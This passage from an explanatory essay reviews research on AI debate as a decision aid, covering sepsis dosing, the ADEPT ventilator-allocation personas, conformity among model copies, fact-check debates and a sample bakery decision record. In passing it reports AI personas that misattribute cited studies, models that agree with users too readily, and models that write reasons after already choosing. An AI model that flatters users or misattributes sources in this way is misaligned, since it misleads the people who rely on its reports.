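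A doctor who wants help is usually hesitating between reasonable treatments, so a more realistic test pairs the clinician's treatment with a neighbouring one, such as the same fluid and slightly more vasopressor. Sukovic and Radanovic also trained a judge on such pairs, and it was less accurate with random features, as one would expect. However, the main results for the debaters come from the easier pairs.

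The judge that improved by 20 or more percentage points was a neural network. The people who judged debates between language models about real-world claims improved by only about 7 to 10 points, and there is no particular reason to expect doctors reading six numbers to improve as much as the network did.

### Survival estimates from old records

The claim that the new policies reduce survival only slightly comes from a method called weighted importance sampling. Past patients can't be treated again under a new policy, so the method uses their recorded outcomes and gives more weight to patients whose actual treatment resembled what the policy would have chosen.

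This gets difficult over a long stay. If a policy had an independent 50% chance of agreeing with the clinician in each window, the chance that a patient with 13 windows received the policy's treatment throughout would be 1 in 2¹³, or 1 in 8,192. Sukovic and Radanovic's test set had only about 2,800 patients. The method can give weight to partial matches, but the estimate may still depend on very few patients.

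In a second check, Sukovic and Radanovic found that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to what the policies recommended. That is encouraging, but doctors may depart furthest from the usual doses for the patients who are already doing worst, and those patients would die more often whatever the policies recommended.

Earlier sepsis models are a reason for caution. Critics found that some recommended nonsensical treatments and consistently under-treated the most severe cases, according to *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026). An experienced doctor would probably notice both problems quickly, but an average over old records can hide them.

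### Medical debates since 2024

Sukovic and Radanovic don't seem to have published a follow-up with doctors as judges. Other researchers have moved to language models, which can explain why a fact matters, and mostly study diagnosis instead of treatment. In *Dialectic-Med* (2026), one agent proposes a diagnosis, a second looks for counter-evidence in the medical images, and a third decides whether the diagnosis stands. The debate ends when the agents converge or find no new counter-evidence.

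Kuai, Xu and colleagues (2026) focus more on the doctor in *Within the MDT Room*. They object that existing systems for debating rare diseases produce a final recommendation and a long log of the discussion, which gives a clinician little chance to inspect the reasoning or step in. Their system turns the debate into a workspace where the clinician can do both. This brings a person back into the procedure, but unlike most diagnoses, a dose of fluid often has no right answer that someone can eventually confirm.

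### What a trial with clinicians would have to measure

A trial should first establish whether doctors make better decisions. Comparing their decisions with what another doctor once did is too weak a standard. The specialist ratings that Sivaraman and colleagues used would be better, because they included between one and four optimal treatments for each patient, so a doctor who chose an equally good alternative wouldn't be marked wrong.

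To be fair, the comparison should also give every group of doctors the full patient record, since a doctor at the bedside has the whole chart and can examine the patient, while the proxy judge saw only six features. The first group would get only the record. The second would also get a recommended treatment, the third a recommendation with SHAP's features, and the fourth the features from a debate between two plausible treatments. If the fourth group does no better than the second, the hospital can skip the debate.

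Doctors should write down a dose before they see any advice, as they did for Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*. The researchers put 38 physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin, and a member of the research team played the nurse. They measured the influence of advice as

(final dose − first dose) / (advised dose − first dose)

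A doctor who starts at 200 ml an hour, sees advice of 400 and settles on 250 has a score of 0.25. The score doesn't measure whether the doctor was right to move, so a study also has to include some bad advice. Festor and colleagues included deliberately unsafe doses. Physicians said they would stop 83% of these, but also 29% of the safe ones. A debate would be an improvement if it led physicians to stop fewer safe doses and at least as many unsafe ones.

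The trial should test resistance to rebuttal, since that is the most distinctive claim in the sepsis work. After a doctor decides on a dose, the researchers could reveal the strongest remaining fact on the other side and see whether the doctor changes it. If evidence from debate-trained agents works on people as it did on the network, doctors who saw it should change their minds less often than doctors who saw evidence from an agent trained alone. The trial should also check that they still change their minds when their first decision was wrong, because otherwise the debate has only made them stubborn.

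Asking doctors whether the debate was useful would be easy but not very informative. Nagendran and colleagues found no correlation between how useful doctors said the explanations were and how closely they followed the accompanying advice. The time a debate takes matters more, because each window lasts only four hours and a doctor has other patients.

None of this would show that more patients survive. If 6% of patients die, as in Sukovic and Radanovic's records, a trial would need about 8,200 patients in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 5% at the usual level of significance. Both groups together would have nearly as many patients as the whole dataset, and it would be hard to justify enrolling them before a smaller trial had shown that the debates improve doctors' decisions.

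## What the record of a debate shows and hides

Suppose the bakery's second shop is losing money a year after it opened, and a new partner wants to know how the owner decided to open it. If an AI system recommended the shop, the partner can read its reasons but perhaps nothing about the alternatives. If the owner judged a debate, the partner can learn from the transcript that the alternative was to deliver bread from one kitchen, that the strongest objection to the shop was the risk of rising rents, and that the consultant answered it with a letter from the landlord.

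This helps the partner tell a bad decision from bad luck. If the landlord promised stable rents in writing and then broke the promise, the owner judged well on the evidence available. If nobody mentioned rents, the bakery should change how it makes decisions.

The partner may still not know why the owner chose the shop. The owner could have decided on any argument in the transcript, or on something nobody mentioned, and a reviewer can learn which only if the judge writes it down. The transcript also may not show which option the AI debaters favoured, or why.

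### ADEPT and the ventilators

*Simulating Ethics* (Zohny, 2025) describes ADEPT, a system built largely to keep a record of debates. AI personas with different ethical positions debate a policy and vote on it, and the software stores every prompt, message and vote. In the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Press Replay on Ethics*, a plain-language account, Zohny claims that reviewers can trace how a recommendation emerged and see which arguments swayed whom.

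In his test case, a group of English hospitals expects 58 patients who need ventilators within 72 hours, but has only 32 ventilators. The personas choose between four rules:

- **Reassessment:** The patients most likely to survive get the ventilators. Staff reassess them every 48 hours and can move a ventilator from a patient who is getting worse to someone else.
- **Tie-break lottery:** Staff rank patients by the same survival score. If patients tie for the last ventilator, they draw lots, with an extra ticket for people from the most deprived areas and for front-line health staff.
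- **No withdrawal:** Staff allocate ventilators once, by the first score, and continue treatment unless the patient dies or treatment becomes futile.
- **Essential-worker bonus:** This works like reassessment, but front-line health and infrastructure workers get an extra point.

Each panel had six personas, all running on OpenAI's o3 model. Each persona had a file that set out its main principle, the questions it asks, how it decides, and which arguments it must avoid. The personas made opening statements, replied to one another, and then voted by secret ballot with a written justification. Zohny held the debate twice and changed two personas in between.

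| Persona | First debate | Second debate |
|---|---|---|
| Disability-rights advocate | Tie-break lottery | Tie-break lottery |
| Intensive-care nurse | Reassessment | Tie-break lottery |
| Consequentialist (judges by results) | Reassessment | Tie-break lottery |
| Virtue ethicist (judges by character) | Tie-break lottery | No withdrawal |
| Catholic bioethicist | Tie-break lottery | – |
| Care ethicist | Tie-break lottery | – |
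| Deontologist (judges by duties) | – | No withdrawal |
| Legal adviser | – | Tie-break lottery |

The tie-break lottery won 4–2 with both sets of personas, although Zohny writes in the plain-language account that the choice of personas "drives everything". The majority and its reasons did differ between the two debates. In the first, supporters of the lottery talked mostly about discrimination, care and the wrong of taking a ventilator from one patient to save another. Legal risk and public trust became more important in the second.

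The first result depended on the two seats that Zohny later changed. The four permanent personas split two against two, so a different pair in those seats could have produced a tie or a win for reassessment.

One debate per panel can't show that the new personas caused the changes. The model's output varies from run to run, and some votes might have changed if the same six personas had debated again. (The abstract says that all four permanent personas changed their final positions, but the table shows that only three changed their votes.) Zohny also suggests that o3 itself may lean towards rules that seem fair and uncontroversial. This could explain both majorities, and changing the personas might not reveal it because they all run on o3. Holding each debate 20 times and repeating the exercise with another model would help separate these explanations.

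The claim that one can see which arguments swayed whom is also doubtful. Zohny says in the plain-language account that the nurse switched to the lottery once the legal adviser had explained the risks. But the nurse's vote for reassessment came from a separate debate. ADEPT asks for only one vote, at the end, so nobody knows how the nurse in the second debate would have voted before hearing the legal adviser. Asking for a vote at the start would have taken almost no extra effort.

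### Mistakes a reviewer can find

The ADEPT transcripts are more useful for finding mistakes. For example, much of the argument was about whether staff may take a ventilator away from a patient, but the winning rule, a lottery, doesn't mention withdrawal. The legal adviser assumed that the rule allowed it only when treatment was futile. The virtue ethicist voted against the rule in the second debate on the grounds that only the no-withdrawal rule guaranteed continued treatment. A hospital that adopted the lottery would still have to decide when, if ever, staff may withdraw a ventilator.

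The consequentialist's figures are also inconsistent. In the first debate, it estimated that reassessment would save six to nine more patients than a fixed allocation. In the second, it estimated that choosing the lottery would reduce the number of survivors by less than 2%. Even if all 58 patients survived, 2% would be about one person. Zohny notes that this persona never explained how it had quantified public trust and legal risk, which it now counted in the lottery's favour.

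The care ethicist cited two studies to support its claims, and Zohny found that both attributions were wrong. A reviewer can find such errors by checking the citations in a stored transcript, but an invented citation looks as credible in the record as a real one. A reviewer who doesn't check may trust the decision more because of it.

### Reasons written after the choice

The ADEPT personas argued as their files instructed, so we can't tell from their arguments why o3 favoured the lottery, if it did. The same is true of any debater with an assigned side. Often this doesn't matter, because the argument that rents will rise is equally good whoever makes it. It does matter if the reviewer suspects the system itself of bias. If a model favours a supplier because the supplier's name appeared often in its training data, neither debater is likely to mention that.

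Even a model that is free to choose its answer may do so before it writes its reasons. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, ran discussions among three copies of the same model. After a copy read the others' messages, they made it answer before it could write any reasoning of its own. When the copy later changed its answer, this forced answer already matched the new one 48.5% to 65.4% of the time, depending on the model. When copies reconsidered alone, it matched 12.6% to 35.4% of the time.

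If a model writes "I now prefer delivery because the lease is too long", it may be justifying a choice it had already made. A reviewer who wants to know what changed the answer should look at the message the model had just read. When Batra and colleagues removed either the answer or the reasoning from such messages, they found that the reasoning had more influence, accounting for 69% of the combined effect in one model.

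Labels also influenced the models. They gave more weight to the same text when the researchers presented it as the model's own earlier opinion, and to a message when the researchers described its writer as having a good track record. A transcript without the labels and instructions therefore leaves out part of what influenced the models. Batra and colleagues tested only three fairly small models, so the size of these effects may be different in the larger models that people usually consult.

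Instructions can also make models appear to disagree. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had committees of two or three models debate 50 political and social questions, which are closer to real choices than exam questions are. With friendly instructions, models reported strong agreement in 70.7% to 96.3% of replies, depending on the committee, compared with 9.5% to 19.3% with hostile instructions. Yet their final answer matched their first in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons. A reviewer who reads a heated transcript without the instructions may think that the committee was deeply divided when it was only following instructions to argue.

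### Agreement that isn't independent

A panel of models judging a debate can drift into agreement, and so can a committee like ADEPT's, though two debaters with assigned sides can't. If the record shows that all five models agreed, some may have changed their answers only because someone asked again, and others may have copied the majority.

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, separated these effects from persuasion by argument. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 multiple-choice exam questions. The researchers took 1,040 questions on which the copies disagreed and had each copy answer again under three separate conditions: alone, after seeing the others' answers, and after seeing their answers and reasoning. This gave 5,200 cases:

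- In 1,923 cases (37%), the copy changed its answer when it reconsidered alone.
- In another 960, it kept its answer when alone but adopted another copy's answer after seeing the answers without reasons. That is 29.3% of the cases in which it had kept its answer alone.
- In another 487, it adopted another copy's answer only after reading the reasoning.

Changes that required reasons were no more reliable than changes that didn't. Of the 487 changes that required reasons, 30% went from wrong to right and 34% from right to wrong. Of the 960 changes made after seeing only answers, 36% went from wrong to right and 31% from right to wrong. A majority vote was right on 77.35% of all the questions both when the copies reconsidered alone and when they read one another's reasoning, but reading the reasoning required processing 57% more text.

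The 37% figure depends partly on how the researchers worded the prompt. On a harder set of questions, GPT-4o changed 16.7% of its answers when told to reconsider and 8.8% when simply told to answer again. Some of the votes in ADEPT may therefore have changed only because the vote was run a second time.

Batra and colleagues found that discussion among three copies of a model raised the share of questions with unanimous wrong answers by 3.1, 3.6 and 7.4 percentage points in the three models, compared with copies that reconsidered alone. Accuracy rose by at most 1.2 points over a simple vote taken before the discussion. When two of the three copies agreed at the start and the group ended unanimous, it chose the original majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time.

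They also estimated how many independent voters the three copies were worth:

*n* = 3 / (1 + 2ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between one copy being right and another being right. Three copies whose mistakes are unrelated have a ρ of 0 and count as three voters, while three that are always right or wrong together have a ρ of 1 and count as one. After twelve rounds of debate on questions they had initially disagreed about, the copies counted as 1.02 to 1.07 voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for copies that had reconsidered alone.

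Using different models may not keep the votes independent, as Shu's panel showed, so the record should include the votes from before the discussion. If a 3–2 split became 5–0 during the discussion, a reviewer should give the final vote about as much weight as the original split.

### Whether people read the other side

A transcript contains the case against the reader's favourite option, but the reader can skip it. In *Argumentative Experience*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024) used an eye tracker to see what 40 people read about questions such as whether humans should colonise space. Participants read debates between AI personas for half of the questions, and used a search tool that showed arguments for and against side by side for the rest.

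The debates didn't make people pay more attention to opposing views than the search tool did. After an adjustment for the number of personas on each side, people spent 52% of their reading time on opposing arguments in the debates and 54% with the search tool, a difference that could be due to chance. The two systems also didn't differ significantly in how far people moved from their original opinions.

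The adjusted figure makes the debates look more balanced than they were. Participants could choose the personas, and on average they picked about one more who agreed with them than disagreed. The figure also excludes cases in which they read only one side. People who chose more opposing personas changed their opinions more, though they may already have been more open to changing them. An organiser can avoid part of the problem by fixing the sides, as in most of the debates described so far, but readers can still skim the arguments.

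People who read the transcript may believe it when it is wrong. *Beyond Detection* (Han, Ma and colleagues, 2025; published at the AI conference AAAI 2026) tested this with ED2D, a debate system for checking news claims. One team of AI agents argues that a claim is true and another argues that it is false, using evidence from sources such as Wikipedia, and a panel of AI judges scores them. The system's verdict was right for 77.9% of 448 claims from the fact-checking site Snopes.

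Two hundred people then judged 20 claims each. Half of the people got claims that ED2D had judged correctly, and the other half got claims it had misjudged. Depending on their group, they saw the claim alone or with ED2D's verdict and transcript, the Snopes article, or both.

| Readers' accuracy | Claim only | ED2D | Snopes | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims, ED2D right | 63.6% | 80.4% | 85.6% | 88.0% |
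| True claims, ED2D right | 67.4% | 81.2% | 88.8% | 92.4% |
| False claims, ED2D wrong | 59.6% | 42.0% | 81.2% | 68.0% |
| True claims, ED2D wrong | 68.8% | 52.0% | 82.8% | 75.6% |

ED2D moved readers towards its verdict by about 15 percentage points when the verdict was right and 17 when it was wrong. The debate did very little to help them tell a right verdict from a wrong one. Also reading a correct fact-check only partly reversed the effect of a wrong verdict.

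On average, the transcripts still helped, because ED2D was usually right. Weighted by how often ED2D was right and wrong on each kind of claim, accuracy comes to about 73% for people who read its transcripts and 65% for people who saw only the claim. But readers who accepted every verdict would have been right 78% of the time. People who had read transcripts with correct verdicts were also more accurate when they judged new claims without help (75.9%, against 66.9% for people who had seen no explanations).

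Each group had only 25 people, and everyone who saw a transcript also saw the verdict, so the experiment can't show which of the two persuaded them. Someone reviewing a past decision can at least read the arguments and form a view before looking at the verdict.

### ArgsBase and its side panel

Few reviewers have time for a full transcript, so most need a shorter version. *ARGSBASE* (Turkstra, Nabhani and Al-Khatib, 2026) presents a system of the same name that produces one during the discussion. A person deliberates with two language models, and a third model moderates. A fourth doesn't take part but updates a side panel with a summary, points of agreement, open questions, and a map of the claims and the reasons for them. Unlike the argument graphs used for ranking, the map has no scores.

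Twelve people tried ArgsBase, and all said it helped them consider several perspectives. They also found the list of agreements useful. But Turkstra and colleagues didn't compare it with an ordinary chatbot or test whether anyone made a better decision. One participant noticed that the models sometimes seemed to agree with the user too readily, so some of the agreements may be flattery. The model that writes the panel can also make mistakes, and each entry would be easier to check if it linked to the messages behind it.

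The open questions are probably the most useful part for a later reviewer, since an objection that nobody answered is easy to miss in a long transcript. Turkstra and colleagues plan to let users download their conversations, which would also let them keep a record.

### A decision record on one page

A short record can contain what a reviewer is most likely to need, with references to the rest. The judge should write down the deciding point straight after the verdict, before reading anyone's summary, because people tend to remember their decisions as tidier than they were. The other side should have had a chance to answer that point, since the sepsis debates suggest that impressive evidence may not hold up when rebutted. Each losing debater should check that the entry on its option includes its best argument.

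The conditions for reopening the decision should be things that people can observe, such as a set number of late deliveries. With a condition like "if Carr proves unreliable," people will argue about what counts as unreliable.

In this invented debate record, a bakery is choosing between three flour suppliers. It uses 24 tonnes of flour a year. Ashby is its current supplier, so one debater argues for keeping Ashby.

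| Entry | Flour supplier |
|---|---|
| Decision | Buy from Carr for 12 months from 1 March. The owner decided on 10 February. |
| Options | Ashby at $800 a tonne, Brook at $720 and Carr at $760. The owner ruled out a fourth mill because it doesn't deliver. |
| Priorities before the debate | Never run out of flour, then keep costs down. |
| Preferences before the debate | The owner preferred Ashby. One model privately preferred Brook and the other Carr. |
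| Debaters | Two different models. The owner drew lots for sides, gave both models all the documents, and told them to defend their own option and attack the other. |
| Verdicts | Carr beat Ashby and Brook, and Ashby beat Brook. A second judge heard Carr against Ashby in the opposite order and chose Carr with 60% confidence. |
| Deciding point | Carr's late deliveries were never more than two days late, and the bakery keeps a week's flour in reserve. |
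| Strongest objection to Carr | Carr was late with 3 of 52 deliveries last year. A longer delay could close the bakery and cost more than the $960 a year it saves compared with Ashby. The reserve covers a delay of up to a week. |
| Case for Ashby | It hasn't been late in six years. It lost because the owner didn't think this was worth $960 a year while the bakery has a reserve. |
| Case for Brook | It would save another $960 a year. It lost because it delivers once a month and the bakery can store only two weeks' flour. |
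| Evidence | The owner checked all three quotes and Carr's delivery log, but not Carr's claim to have a second mill. |
| Open question | Will Carr raise its price after the harvest? |
| Reopen the decision if | Carr is more than three days late twice in any three months, its price reaches $800, its second mill turns out not to exist, or the bakery gets room for a month's flour. |
| Full record | The transcripts, instructions and documents are in the purchasing folder. |

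If Carr is four days late twice in June, the owner can return to the case for Ashby without starting again. Ashby's price may have changed by then, so the owner should ask for a new quote. If the bakery rents a storeroom, the owner should reconsider Brook instead, because the reason it lost no longer applies.
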